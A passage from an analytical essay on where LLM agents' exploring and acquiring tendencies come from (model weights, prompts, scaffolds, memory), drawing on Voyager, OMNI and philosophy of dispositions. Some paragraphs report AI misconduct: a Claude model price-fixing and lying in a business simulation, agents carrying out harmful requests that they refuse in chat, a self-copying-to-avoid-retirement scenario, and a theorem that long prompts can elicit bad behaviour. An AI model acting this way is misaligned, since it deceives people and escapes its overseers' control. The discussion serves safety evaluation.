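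If the account holds for Voyager, GPT-4 was simulating its Assistant, which acted as a mentor because the prompt called for one. This reading is tentative because most of the models that Marks and colleagues discuss came out well after the version of GPT-4 used in Voyager. Even if it is right, a helpful Assistant would adopt the player's ambitions without having similar ones of its own.

### Letting a model decide what is interesting

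Some researchers have built systems that depend on a model's sense of what is worth doing. They work on *open-endedness*, the attempt to write programs that invent and learn new tasks indefinitely. Such a program needs a way to avoid pointless tasks. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that could spend forever rearranging silverware into slightly different positions. Each arrangement is new and learnable, but people wouldn't consider it progress.

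Earlier researchers tried to measure what is interesting with formulas that reward novelty or diversity. Zhang and colleagues argue that these formulas fail because agents can score well without doing anything worthwhile, for instance by producing many solutions that differ only superficially. They propose asking a language model instead, because people often write about what they find interesting or boring, and the model has learned from that writing.

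In OMNI, the language model's weights stay fixed and it doesn't act in the environment. A separate, smaller network learns the tasks through reinforcement learning, and the language model helps decide which ones it practises. The program first gives each task a weight, w, based on how much the agent's success rate has recently changed. This favours tasks that the agent is currently learning or forgetting. The language model then labels each task as interesting or boring, which sets a multiplier, m, of 1 for interesting tasks and 0.001 for boring ones. The chance of practising task *i* is:

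P(task *i*) = w_i × m_i / (sum of w × m over all tasks)

If two tasks show the same learning progress, the agent is therefore a thousand times more likely to practise the interesting one.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, using GPT-3 as the judge. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones (repeats such as collecting several pieces of wood) and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. They also tested it with GPT-4 in BabyAI, a simple grid world with 1,364 possible tasks. They compared OMNI with choosing tasks at random and with learning progress alone. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs, where a task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time.

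| How the program chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| Learning progress and the language model (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 8 |

OMNI's agent learned more tasks overall in Crafter, even though the program steered it away from most of them. The results were almost the same when the researchers replaced the language model with an oracle, an idealised judge of which tasks were interesting.

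These are large improvements, but the test was fairly easy for the language model. The researchers had decided in advance which Crafter tasks were interesting, and most people could see that collecting seven pieces of wood is a minor variation on collecting one. OMNI also did better than the alternatives when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones or rewordings of them. None of the comparisons included a novelty formula, so the case against those formulas depends on the researchers' argument and on problems in earlier work.

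The language model also had plenty of guidance. In Crafter and BabyAI, the prompt included examples of how to pick interesting tasks and a goal of learning "as many interestingly different skills as possible". The results therefore support the weak claim. They show that a model can apply people's sense of what is interesting when asked to, and that this makes a real difference to what an agent learns.

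In a third test, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 received the same kind of goal but no examples, and it had to invent the tasks. In one case, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't yet pick up the apple or open the fridge. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine, on the grounds that simple interactions with familiar objects should come next. OMNI's agent again learned more tasks than the alternatives. Much as in Voyager, GPT-4 turned a vague goal of variety into specific tasks.

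*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) also has the language model create the world in which each task takes place. The program keeps an archive of tasks that its agents have learned or failed. It picks one at random, retrieves the most similar tasks and prompts the model for a task that is new, interesting and learnable. A model then writes code for a physics simulator that defines the objects, the reward and when an attempt ends. For a task like crossing a bridge with moving segments, the code would reward progress across the bridge and end the attempt if the robot fell off. Before training starts, a model compares the task with similar ones in the archive in a separate call, and the program discards the task if the model judges it uninteresting.

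Go-Explore is an older method in which an agent keeps an archive of situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) has a language model choose which situation to return to, what to do there, and whether anything it finds is interesting enough to keep. The model has more control than in OMNI because it selects actions as well as judging results. But the program first gives the model a description of the overall Go-Explore strategy, so the instruction to explore still comes from the prompt. The paper describes the model as a proxy for human judgement, which again fits the weak claim.

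### Whether knowing what is interesting amounts to wanting it

An obvious objection is that all of this shows knowledge but not desire. A stamp collector's biographer might know which stamp the collector would want next without wanting it himself. The language model in OMNI is like the biographer, since it labels the tasks while a different network spends millions of steps learning them.

The best reply draws on Andreas's argument that a model's representation of a goal can influence what it writes as a person's intention would. If the biographer's notes went straight to an auction house that treated each one as a bid, stamps would start to arrive, however the biographer felt about them. Voyager's program similarly tries to carry out every task that GPT-4 proposes. As long as the prompt sets up the roles of ambitious player and mentor, GPT-4's knowledge of what such a player would want has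 much the same effect as wanting it.

Marks and colleagues add a reason to think this is how assistants come to pursue goals at all. A model that can simulate many people pursuing many goals already has flexible mechanisms for acting on a goal. Reusing those mechanisms is a simpler way to fit the post-training examples than building new ones, and they expect training to favour the simpler solution. If so, the knowledge that the objection sets aside also produces an assistant's goal-directed behaviour.

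The reply is a good defense of the weak claim, but not of the strong one. People's desires affect what they do even when nobody has raised the subject, but the biographer stops bidding as soon as the book is finished. The coin-flip experiment found a preference that was closer to a desire in this sense, but that preference had nothing to do with collecting or exploring.

Faldor and colleagues added the second check partly because the model couldn't see the whole archive when it proposed a task, and partly because models are often better at judging work than producing it. A model's taste may therefore be better than its proposals, which is a further reason for caution. This gap would be unsurprising if taste were a kind of knowledge that a prompt has to draw out. But people also fall short of their own taste, so the gap doesn't settle the matter.

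### What remains after someone deletes the prompt

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's safety argument depends on people being able to control an agent by editing its stated goal. If the elicitation view is right, deleting that goal removes one way of eliciting the behaviour but leaves its basis in the weights. Different wording from another developer, a user or a note in the agent's memory could bring the behaviour back.

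A prompt may draw out a behaviour without appearing to ask for it. Marks and colleagues describe research by Lu and colleagues in which certain conversations, such as emotional ones, caused models to drift away from their usual Assistant character. Marks and colleagues also mention a simulation in which someone asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business and maximise its profits. The model colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. The goal it was given did call for acquisition, but did not mention lying or price-fixing.

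If only the weak claim is true, the danger comes mainly from prompts that ask for acquisition or set a goal that rewards it, and checking prompts carefully would catch many of them. If the strong claim is true, an apparently harmless prompt could also be dangerous, and developers would have to test a model under many prompts or change its weights.

Marks and colleagues suggest that a model's tendencies could be changed by adding to its training data stories about AI systems that behave well. They cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who added more descriptions of either good or bad AI behaviour to the pretraining data. The resulting assistants behaved better or worse accordingly, even after post-training.

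## The view that the drive belongs to model, prompt and memory together

On a third view, which can be called the *system view*, the tendency to explore and acquire exists only while the model, the prompts, the control loop and the memory act on one another. That would explain why Voyager might stop exploring if someone either rewrote its prompts, as the scaffold view suggests, or retrained its model, as the elicitation view suggests.

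A heating system works in a similar way. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an old example from AI research in which a few rules turn a furnace on when a room falls below 70 degrees Fahrenheit and off when it rises above 72. On a cold day the room repeatedly warms and cools for as long as the system runs. The furnace only makes heat, the rules only compare numbers, and the room only loses warmth to the outside. An engineer could calculate the oscillation from the three together, but it makes little sense to ask which one it belongs to.

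Voyager runs in a loop in which each completed task changes the inventory and the task list that GPT-4 receives in the next curriculum call. Without the program, GPT-4 would propose one task and do nothing more, and the program needs GPT-4 to supply the tasks it passes on. If the inventory, the surroundings and the task list never changed, GPT-4 would receive the same context every time. At Voyager's low temperature setting, it would give much the same answer each time, and the agent would not explore.

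### A version that experiments could refute

It isn't enough to say that the drive needs all the parts, because Voyager also needs electricity. A more useful version of the view is that the effect of one part depends on the others. Suppose that b(m, s) is how much an agent acquires with model m and scaffold s, where the scaffold includes the prompts and memory. The parts might simply add up:

b(m, s) = f(m) + g(s)

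Swapping one model for another would then make the same difference in every scaffold, and people could say how much of that difference was due to the model. Or there might be a further term:

b(m, s) = f(m) + g(s) + h(m, s)

Statisticians call h an *interaction*. If h is large, a model that makes one agent more acquisitive may make another less so, and there is no general answer to how much the model contributes. The system view is then the claim that h is large for exploring and acquiring. Testing this would require trying several models in several scaffolds, which the Voyager experiments did only on a small scale.

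### How the skill library works

The skill library is the part of Voyager's memory that Wang and colleagues tested most directly. When a program passes the check, the scaffold sends the code to GPT-3.5, which describes what the program does in at most six sentences. Another OpenAI model turns the description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The scaffold stores the program under that embedding.

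For a new task, GPT-3.5 first writes a general suggestion for how to do it. The scaffold combines the suggestion with feedback from the game, embeds the result, and picks the five stored programs with the nearest embeddings. It then adds their code to the prompt for the code-writing call. The scaffold searches again before every attempt, so it may pick different programs after a failure. In 309 test searches, the right program was among the five 96.5% of the time and ranked first 80.2% of the time.

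GPT-4 can then write a new program that calls the old ones. One program in the library smelts five pieces of raw iron. It checks whether the agent has a furnace and, if not, calls an earlier program that crafts one. A program for catching five fish calls one that makes a fishing rod. GPT-4 doesn't have to work out how to make a furnace or fishing rod again, and later programs can call the smelting program.

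### What the library adds

Removing Voyager's skill library made little difference at first. Without it, the agent made its first stone tool after an average of 9 rounds of code, compared with 11 with it. Iron tools took 29 rounds instead of 21. Only one of the three runs with the library reached diamond tools, and none of the three without it did. Without the library, the number of items found also levelled off late in the run. The library seems to matter more as tasks build on one another, though with so few runs the smaller differences could easily be chance.

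Removing the skill library made the agent level off, as the system view would predict, but probably because the agent lost ability rather than drive. The curriculum call, in which GPT-4 proposes the next task, never receives the library. It does receive the list of completed tasks each time, so that list is more likely to support the exploring itself, but the researchers never tried removing it.

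Wang and colleagues also removed the library for the new-world test, in which the agent had to get one of four items. They gave the library to AutoGPT as well, and allowed each agent up to 50 rounds:

| Agent | Successes without the library | Rounds needed | Successes with the library | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 11 of 12 | 26 to 36 | 12 of 12 | 18 to 21 |
| AutoGPT | 0 of 12 | – | 4 of 12 | 30 to 39 |

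The ranges cover the averages for the different items. Voyager without the library still did far better than AutoGPT with it, so other parts of Voyager's program, probably including the check on whether a task had succeeded, mattered more than the library for these tasks.

With the library, AutoGPT succeeded four more times and Voyager only once more. Voyager had failed only once without it, so it could not have improved by more, and the difference may not reflect an interaction between library and agent. The test also measured competence at tasks that people had set.

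### Whether a goal moves with the skills

AutoGPT's improvement shows that a skill can move from one agent to another as a file, without changing the weights. It is less clear whether a goal can move this way.

The stored programs contain small goals. The fishing program tries again when the game interrupts it, and it gets a rod if the agent lacks one. But it stops at five fish and has no instruction to look for something new afterwards. That instruction is in the curriculum prompt, which AutoGPT didn't receive.

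A library could still bias an agent towards acquiring things. Nearly all of Voyager's programs gather or make something, because the curriculum prompt allowed little else. If a designer included those programs in the prompt for choosing the next task, the model might well favour tasks that the programs could help with. Voyager's design rules out this direct influence, but another agent's might not.

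The new-world test couldn't detect such a pull because the agent had assigned tasks. A better test would give the library to an agent with no goal, or with a goal unrelated to collecting, and record everything the agent picked up.

Goal text can also be transferred as a file, but GPT-4 with an acquisitive goal gathered almost nothing in ReAct and Reflexion. This is some of the best support for the system view in Voyager's experiments, although the low item counts may again reflect a lack of ability.

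### Weights and code as one kind of memory

If a stored program can serve the same purpose as knowledge in the weights, it may seem arbitrary to credit one to the model and the other to its surroundings. Sumers and colleagues avoid this division by classifying agents with ideas from Soar, an older design for AI agents that act by applying if-then rules. Soar's *working memory* holds the agent's current perceptions and goals. Its long-term memory consists of *semantic memory* for facts, *episodic memory* for past events and *procedural memory* for the rules themselves. Soar can also add rules to its procedural memory, in effect changing its own program.

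Sumers and colleagues argue that a language model resembles a very large set of such rules. Given a prompt X, the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation Y:

P(Y | X)

Choosing a continuation is then like applying the rule "replace X with X followed by Y", except that the choice is partly random. The weights set the probabilities, so they determine what the agent does much as rules do. Sumers and colleagues therefore count the weights as implicit procedural memory and the agent's code as explicit procedural memory.

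By this classification, Voyager's procedural memory grew throughout each run even though GPT-4's weights stayed the same, so the fixed weights are not good evidence that the agent as a whole didn't change.

This is a weaker reason to think the drive is spread across the system, partly because other researchers classify the parts differently. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) also treats skills as procedural memory, but it treats the weights as semantic memory and vector databases, which store items by their embeddings, as episodic memory. Voyager keeps its skills in a vector database, so by that scheme its library is procedural in content and episodic in storage. In *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) count skill libraries as tools and the model as the agent, though they admit that some kinds of memory blur the boundary. These categories are useful for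 comparing designs, but none of them was meant to identify which part of a system a drive belongs to.

The difference between weights and code also matters for controlling an agent. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) points out that when training puts a procedure into the weights, people can't inspect it or handle it separately. Anyone with Voyager's library could open it and delete the fishing program, which is much easier than deleting what GPT-4 knows about fishing. Some researchers argue that text in the context works like a temporary change to the weights, but even then the text would be much easier to read than the weights.

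### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook. Otto hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook plays the role that memory plays for Inga, and that part of his mind is therefore outside his head.

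"The Extended Mind" adds a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but has written the wrong address for the museum in his notebook, so he walks to 51st Street. Two copies of Voyager with the same weights but different skill libraries could diverge in the same way.

A notebook has to meet certain conditions to count as part of a mind. The blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* quotes four of them from Clark and Chalmers, and they can be applied to both the skill library and the goal text:

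| Condition | Skill library | Goal text |
|---|---|---|
| Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant | Yes. The program searches it before every attempt at writing code. | Yes. Every curriculum call includes it. |
| He can get at the information easily | Yes. The search is automatic and usually finds the right program. | Yes. |
| He automatically accepts what he reads | Partly. The prompt tells GPT-4 to reuse programs as much as possible, but it can write its own. | Mostly. Post-training taught GPT-4 to follow instructions. |
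| He accepted the information in the past, and it is there for that reason | Yes, if GPT-4's check on success counts as acceptance. | No. The researchers wrote it. |

The library is therefore a fairly good candidate for part of Voyager's memory. The goal text is more like a note a stranger left in Otto's notebook. A defender of the system view could drop the last condition, since people also take on ambitions from their parents without deciding to. But then it is hard to explain why an order from a boss isn't part of an employee's mind.

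Otto's notebook holds a belief, but the desire to see the exhibition is in Otto himself, and Twin Otto has the same desire. The example therefore supports the idea that Voyager's knowledge extends beyond GPT-4 better than the idea that its drive does.

Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that the mind includes only what a person can take everywhere, so notebooks and calculators are just extras. They reply that a resource needs to be reliably available when needed, and that brains aren't perfectly reliable either, since people sleep and get drunk. Voyager's library passes this test because it was always available during a run. But the researchers could remove it without stopping the agent, or give it to a different agent, which nobody can do with Inga's memory.

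Another objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns the address when he looks. Clark and Chalmers answer that this adds a pointless step to every explanation of what Otto does, because the notebook is a constant in his life. Their answer is less convincing for AI agents, because developers often change an agent's prompts or memory while keeping the same model. A person trying to understand the agent therefore needs to know about the step in which the model reads them.

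Critics can also say that something may constantly affect a mind without being part of it. The original argument claims both that some of a person's thinking can take place outside the brain and that particular beliefs can be located there. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates these two claims and regards the second as more contentious.

Someone building agents may not need to settle any of this. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) cite Clark and Chalmers for the practical point that where designers draw the line between an agent and its environment affects how well the agent works, without endorsing the stronger claims about what a mind is. The system view of Voyager's drive doesn't depend on those claims either. It holds that the model, prompt and memory jointly produce the tendency to explore and acquire, which could be true even if Voyager has no mind.

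### Why a model's answers may not describe an agent

If a tendency belongs to the whole system, testing the model alone should often give the wrong answer about the agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that it does. Researchers often assess a model's safety by describing a situation in a few sentences and asking the model what it would do. To draw conclusions about agents from the answers, they have to assume that the answers carry over to the same model inside a scaffold, an assumption Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call *scaffold-generalization*.

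They illustrate the problem with a model that might copy itself to avoid being replaced. In a questionnaire, the model is told that its company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent in that position might instead receive a fire-safety policy, a list of files, chat messages about lunch and a cheerful email mentioning tomorrow's update. It would have to work out for itself that there was a decision to make.

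An agent's inputs are longer and messier than a questionnaire, and less likely to highlight the moral question. Its outputs differ too, because it can combine many small actions through its tools, while a questionnaire usually offers a few fixed answers. It also interacts with its environment over many steps and can adjust its plans as it goes. Finally, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say that its internal processing differs, since the scaffold prompts the model to plan and gives it memories.

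Supporters of this view cite evidence that models often change their answers when someone rewords a question in a way that shouldn't matter. They also cite a study in which a model with access to tools scored 27.3% on a set of questions about dates and times, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools. In another study, a simple scaffold raised the success rate on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. These last two results concern ability rather than drive.

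Two other studies they cite are closer to the question of drive. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out when run as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues took a model that had learned to misbehave and gave it standard post-training based on human preferences. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

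Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and say it is an open empirical question whether scaffold-generalization holds. They don't know how much models and agents generally differ. They also accept that well-designed questionnaires may be valid for models that people use only in chats.

A supporter of the elicitation view could accept all of this evidence. Dispositions depend on conditions, so the same weights might hold a disposition to refuse in chats and another to comply when the model runs as an agent. The studies are a good reason to test the agent as well as the model, but they don't show whether the dispositions found in the agent were already in the weights.

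*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) comes closer to measuring the interaction because it tests several models in several scaffolds. One scaffold, called map-reduce, breaks a problem into pieces, sends them to separate model calls and combines the answers. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered the safety score of Anthropic's model Opus by 16.8 percentage points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. A large h would produce opposite effects like these, which nearly cancel when the two models are averaged.

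The rest of the paper's results are less favourable to the system view. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 33 times as much. Two other scaffolds gave average scores within two points of asking the model directly. Map-reduce also removed the multiple-choice options from the questions it passed on, and such a format change can shift scores by 5 to 20 points, so part of the effect may come from how the researchers scored the answers. The safety scores don't measure exploring or acquiring, so they show that a strong interaction is possible but not that Voyager has one.

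### What an engineer should change

An engineer could object that the system view leaves the question unanswered. To stop an agent from hoarding, the engineer has to edit a particular part of the system, and attributing the tendency to the model, prompt and memory together doesn't help them choose which part.

The heating system suggests a partial answer. An engineer could slow the rise and fall in temperature by insulating the room or by widening the gap between the thermostat's two settings, depending on what each change costs and what else it affects. If the insulation worked, that wouldn't show that the oscillation had been in the walls. Similarly, limiting Voyager's loop would end its exploring immediately, but that wouldn't show that the loop had contained all of the drive.

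Jiang and colleagues compare training an agent's model with changing its tools and memory. Training is expensive and can make the model forget other things, but it allows broad changes. Changing the tools and memory costs less and lets developers upgrade one component at a time, although the fixed model limits what these changes can achieve. Their main concern is performance, so a developer worried about hoarding would also want to know which change is hardest to undo.

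The right choice also depends on who is making it. A company that trains a model can't control most of the scaffolds that others build around it, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out, so fixing its own scaffold protects only its own agents. They also warn that a model trained to behave well in one scaffold may not do so in another. A developer who uses a model through an API, as Voyager's developers did, may be able to change only the prompts, loop and memory. On the system view, both should test their changes in the complete agents that people will run.

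The engineer's complaint still has some merit, because the parts don't all matter equally. Voyager kept exploring without its skill library, though less successfully, but it would have stopped without its loop. Researchers could also put the same part, such as the model, into many different agents. If the tendency to acquire always went with that part, it would be reasonable to say that the drive belonged to it, and the system view would be wrong about those agents.

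## How to tell a disposition from an instruction obeyed

Putting the same model into many agents would help show whether the drive comes from the prompt or the model only if people could recognise an acquisitive model. But a proposal to mine a diamond looks the same whether the model is following an instruction or acting on its own inclination.

People who evaluate AI systems distinguish between a capability, what a system can do, and a *propensity*, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes as what it "tends to do". Voyager's runs show that GPT-4 can propose acquisitive tasks. Whether it tends to depends on what it would do under other prompts, and philosophers have argued for decades about how to answer such questions.

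### Triggers, masks and mimics

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers describe such a disposition by its *stimulus condition* (here, a blow) and its *manifestation* (breaking). In the simplest analysis discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred.

For Voyager, M is proposing a task that gains the player something new. C is less clear. The weak elicitation claim takes it to be a prompt that asks for such tasks, while the strong claim takes it to be any request for a next task.

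A disposition can also be *masked*, meaning that something prevents it from showing even when its trigger occurs. A fragile glass can survive a blow if it is packed carefully, but it is still fragile. Similarly, an instruction to collect only what the current task needs could mask a model's tendency to hoard, which would show once another developer left the instruction out.

The opposite case is *mimicking*, in which something behaves as if it had a disposition it lacks. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish, which isn't fragile, and someone who hates styrofoam and tears the dish apart on hearing it struck. The dish ends up broken after a blow, as a fragile one would. On the scaffold view, GPT-4 similarly mimics an acquisitive model because it is following the instruction in Voyager's prompt to seek rare resources.

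The dish's enemy acts from outside, whereas an obedient model's answer comes from its own weights, so the comparison isn't exact. Obedience is also a disposition, so the question is which disposition produced the task. Lewis's reply to the styrofoam case, that fragile things break through a direct and standard process and the dish does not, suggests a way to find out. An instruction to avoid diamonds should work about as well as an instruction to find them if a diamond task came from obedience, and less well if the model leans towards diamonds.

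A third kind of interference changes the disposition itself. In one example, a device called an electro-fink detects that a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live just in time. A prompt can't change a model's weights, but a scaffold could have a similar effect by switching to a differently trained model whenever a task involved resources.

Philosophers disagree about what the packed glass is disposed to do. Choi and Gundersen say it is disposed to break under a blow only when the packing is absent. Lewis held that an object's dispositions depend on its internal make-up, so packed and unpacked copies of a glass would have the same dispositions. The disagreement between the elicitation and system views is partly the same. If one copy of GPT-4 runs in a scaffold that restrains it and another in a scaffold that doesn't, people can disagree about whether the copies have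 the same dispositions even if they agree about what each would do under every prompt, which is all that experiments can measure.

Post-training makes a model's dispositions harder to identify, since it may put restraint into the same weights as the tendency it restrains. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird discuss the similar idea that a person has a straightforward disposition to follow a rule, masked by their own contrary dispositions. They reject it because some of those contrary dispositions are relatively permanent and intrinsic to the person. By the same reasoning, a model that learned to hoard in pretraining and to hold back in post-training would not be disposed to hoard. But a model's restraint may not be very permanent, since some models that refuse harmful requests in a chat carry them out as agents. Where a change of setting removes the restraint so easily,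 it seems fair to say that the restraint masks the disposition.

Dispositions also come in degrees. Manley and Wasserman propose that an object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. This definition suits language models because researchers can run a model under hundreds of prompts and count how often it does M. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says these proportions are very hard to determine when the cases are so varied and infinite in number. Prompts raise the same problem. If half of a supposedly neutral set of prompts mentioned treasure, almost any model would appear disposed to acquire things.

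### A model as a mixture of types

A way to put numbers on a leaning is to treat a model as a mixture of the types of agent it could write as:

p(y | c) = Σ_z p(z | c) × p(y | z, c)

Here c is the context, y is the output, and z is a type of agent, such as an ambitious miner or a contented farmer. The term p(z | c) is the probability of each type given the context, and p(y | z, c) is the probability that an agent of that type would write the output in that context. The sum Σ_z runs over all types.

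The formula adapts one from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). They wanted to explain why GPT-3, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", predicts "Polish" as the most likely next word, although nobody had explicitly trained it to learn from examples. They suggest that documents have underlying concepts, such as the pattern of a short biography, which a model has to infer to predict the text well. When it reads a prompt, it infers the concept that the examples share. This is *Bayesian inference*, in which the starting probability of each possibility, the *prior*, changes in proportion to how well that possibility explains the evidence.

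Xie and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting, a model's predictions approach the best possible as examples accumulate. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly, and that the prompt's concept is one of those behind the training data and distinct enough from the others. They also trained small networks on an artificial dataset and found that in-context learning depended on the data having this structure. Larger networks learned better in context than smaller ones even when both predicted the training data equally well, which the theory doesn't explain. Treating z as a type of agent goes beyond this work, though it resembles Andreas's idea that a model infers the writer behind a text.

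An invented example shows what the formula implies. Before reading any relevant instructions, model A gives an acquisitive type a probability of 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. Model B gives it 10%, or 1 to 9. To keep things simple, the acquisitive type always proposes gathering something and the other types never do. Bayes's rule then gives:

odds after the prompt = odds before the prompt × strength of the prompt

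A prompt's strength is how many times more likely the prompt would be if the acquisitive type were involved than if it were not. A prompt that favours this type by 1,000 to 1 raises model A's odds to 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%. Model B reaches the same probability with a strength of only about 91.

| Strength of the prompt | Model A proposes gathering | Model B proposes gathering |
|---|---|---|
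| 1 (no evidence either way) | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9% | 53% |
| 91 | 48% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.90% | 99.99% |

Strong prompts make the models almost impossible to tell apart. In the bottom row, A proposes something other than gathering about once in 1,000 answers and B about once in 11,000, so a researcher with a few hundred answers would probably see no difference. Voyager's goal text, criteria and labels nearly all pointed the same way, so its prompt may have been strong enough to hide a difference like this.

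The two models can be told apart by how strong a prompt each needs. Prompt strength can be measured in *bits*, where each extra bit doubles the strength. Model A needs about 10 bits to reach 91%, and model B needs about 6.5. The gap of about 3.5 bits would be the same for any target, because it comes only from the difference in prior odds. Researchers therefore learn more from weak prompts, near the point where behaviour changes, than from strong ones.

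Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested an equation of this kind on real models. They showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example exchanges in which the answers fitted a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and measured how likely the model's next answer was to fit too. Their equation gives the log odds of a fitting answer as a prior term plus an evidence term that grows more slowly than the number of examples.

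They also changed the prior term directly through *activation steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity as it runs. The model needed fewer examples to adopt a persona when they steered it towards that persona. The equation predicted how many examples the model would need to adopt each persona, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed numbers. With many examples, the model nearly always gave the persona's answer regardless of the steering, much as in the bottom row of the table.

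This is good support for measuring a leaning by how much context is needed to bring it out. The models were small, though, and answering yes or no to statements is very different from playing Minecraft. Researchers also disagree about whether in-context learning is really Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the *martingale property*, which roughly means that a learner should expect its future predictions to match its present ones on average. Bayesian learners have this property when the order of the data doesn't matter. The mixture formula may therefore be a useful approximation without describing what happens inside a model.

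The strength of a prompt depends partly on what the model has learned about how acquisitive people write. The same sentence might provide 10 bits of evidence to one model and 4 to another. This makes it hard to tell whether a model that needs little prompting has a high prior for acquisitive behavior or just responds strongly to those words.

### Why eliciting a behaviour shows little

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used a similar mixture to prove a theorem about unwanted behaviour. They divide a model's output into a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, which has a share α of the total. For any α above zero, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad component. The prompt length that guarantees this grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the bad component a thousand times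 rarer adds a fixed amount to the length.

The theorem applies only if the bad component behaves badly on average under every prompt and its text stays distinguishable from the good component's as the prompt gets longer. A behaviour that a model produces only by a fluke of word choice might not meet these conditions. Nobody knows how to extract such components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used specially trained models as stand-ins in their experiments on a chat version of Llama 2. The results were consistent with the theory.

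Wolf and colleagues don't discuss exploring or collecting, but a model trained on human writing very probably gives some share of its output to acquisitive characters. If the theorem applies, a long enough prompt could make such a character dominate. That would show only that the share wasn't zero, not that the model is disposed to be acquisitive without such a prompt.

A behaviour that appears after a short, mild prompt is better evidence of a disposition, but prompt length can also mislead. Wolf and colleagues point out that a rarer component of a model's behaviour may need a shorter prompt if it is easier to distinguish from the rest. In their estimates for two behaviours, the bad component was about five times as distinguishable in the post-trained model as in the pretrained one. They conjecture that post-training can make an unwanted behaviour both rarer and easier to elicit.

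### Removing the goal

Since strong prompts hide the differences between models, the obvious experiment is to take the goal text away. Suppose researchers put two models into the same scaffold, with and without the goal text, and count how many of 100 proposed tasks would gain the player something new. The numbers are invented:

| | Goal text present | Goal text absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 5 |
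| Model B | 95 | 40 |

Models A and B look identical when the prompt includes the goal text. Without it, model A almost stops gathering, and the five tasks it still completes might be things like eating, which any player has to do. Model B continues at a lower rate and completes 40 tasks. The scaffold view, that the drive comes from the prompt, predicts that every model will behave like A. B's 40 tasks are evidence of a disposition to gather in its weights, although the goal text still accounts for more than half of its gathering.

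The system view's formula gives a large interaction for these numbers, because changing the model makes no difference in one column and a difference of 35 in the other. This isn't good evidence for the system view, since the goal text may have pushed both models to the maximum. A milder goal, such as "look around", would bring both below the maximum and show whether the gap returns.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, found a similar pattern in simpler tendencies. They gave twelve models multiple-choice questions that could reveal, for example, a preference for red over blue. If a red pot contained $100 and a blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red would lead to the wrong choice. If the blue pot contained $200, only a strong preference would lead to that mistake. The questions were easy, so wrong answers, unlike Voyager's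 item counts, reflected a model's leanings more than its ability.

Each model answered with no opening instructions and then under seven prompts, graded from a strong push one way to a strong push the other. Without instructions, Gemma 3 leaned towards red, scoring 1.11 on a scale where the strongest prompts were meant to produce 3 and −3, while Llama 3.3 was almost neutral at −0.02. Yet both models followed the prompts closely, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.96 between the prompted and measured preferences. Most models were similarly easy to steer on most tendencies, but Nemotron's introversion hardly changed with the prompts (a correlation of 0.12). A similar test for acquisitiveness could measure how many extra steps an agent will take to get an item it doesn't need.

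Deleting the sentence that states the goal would not be enough to remove it from an agent like Voyager, because other parts of the prompt, such as the task patterns and the sample answer, also encourage gathering.

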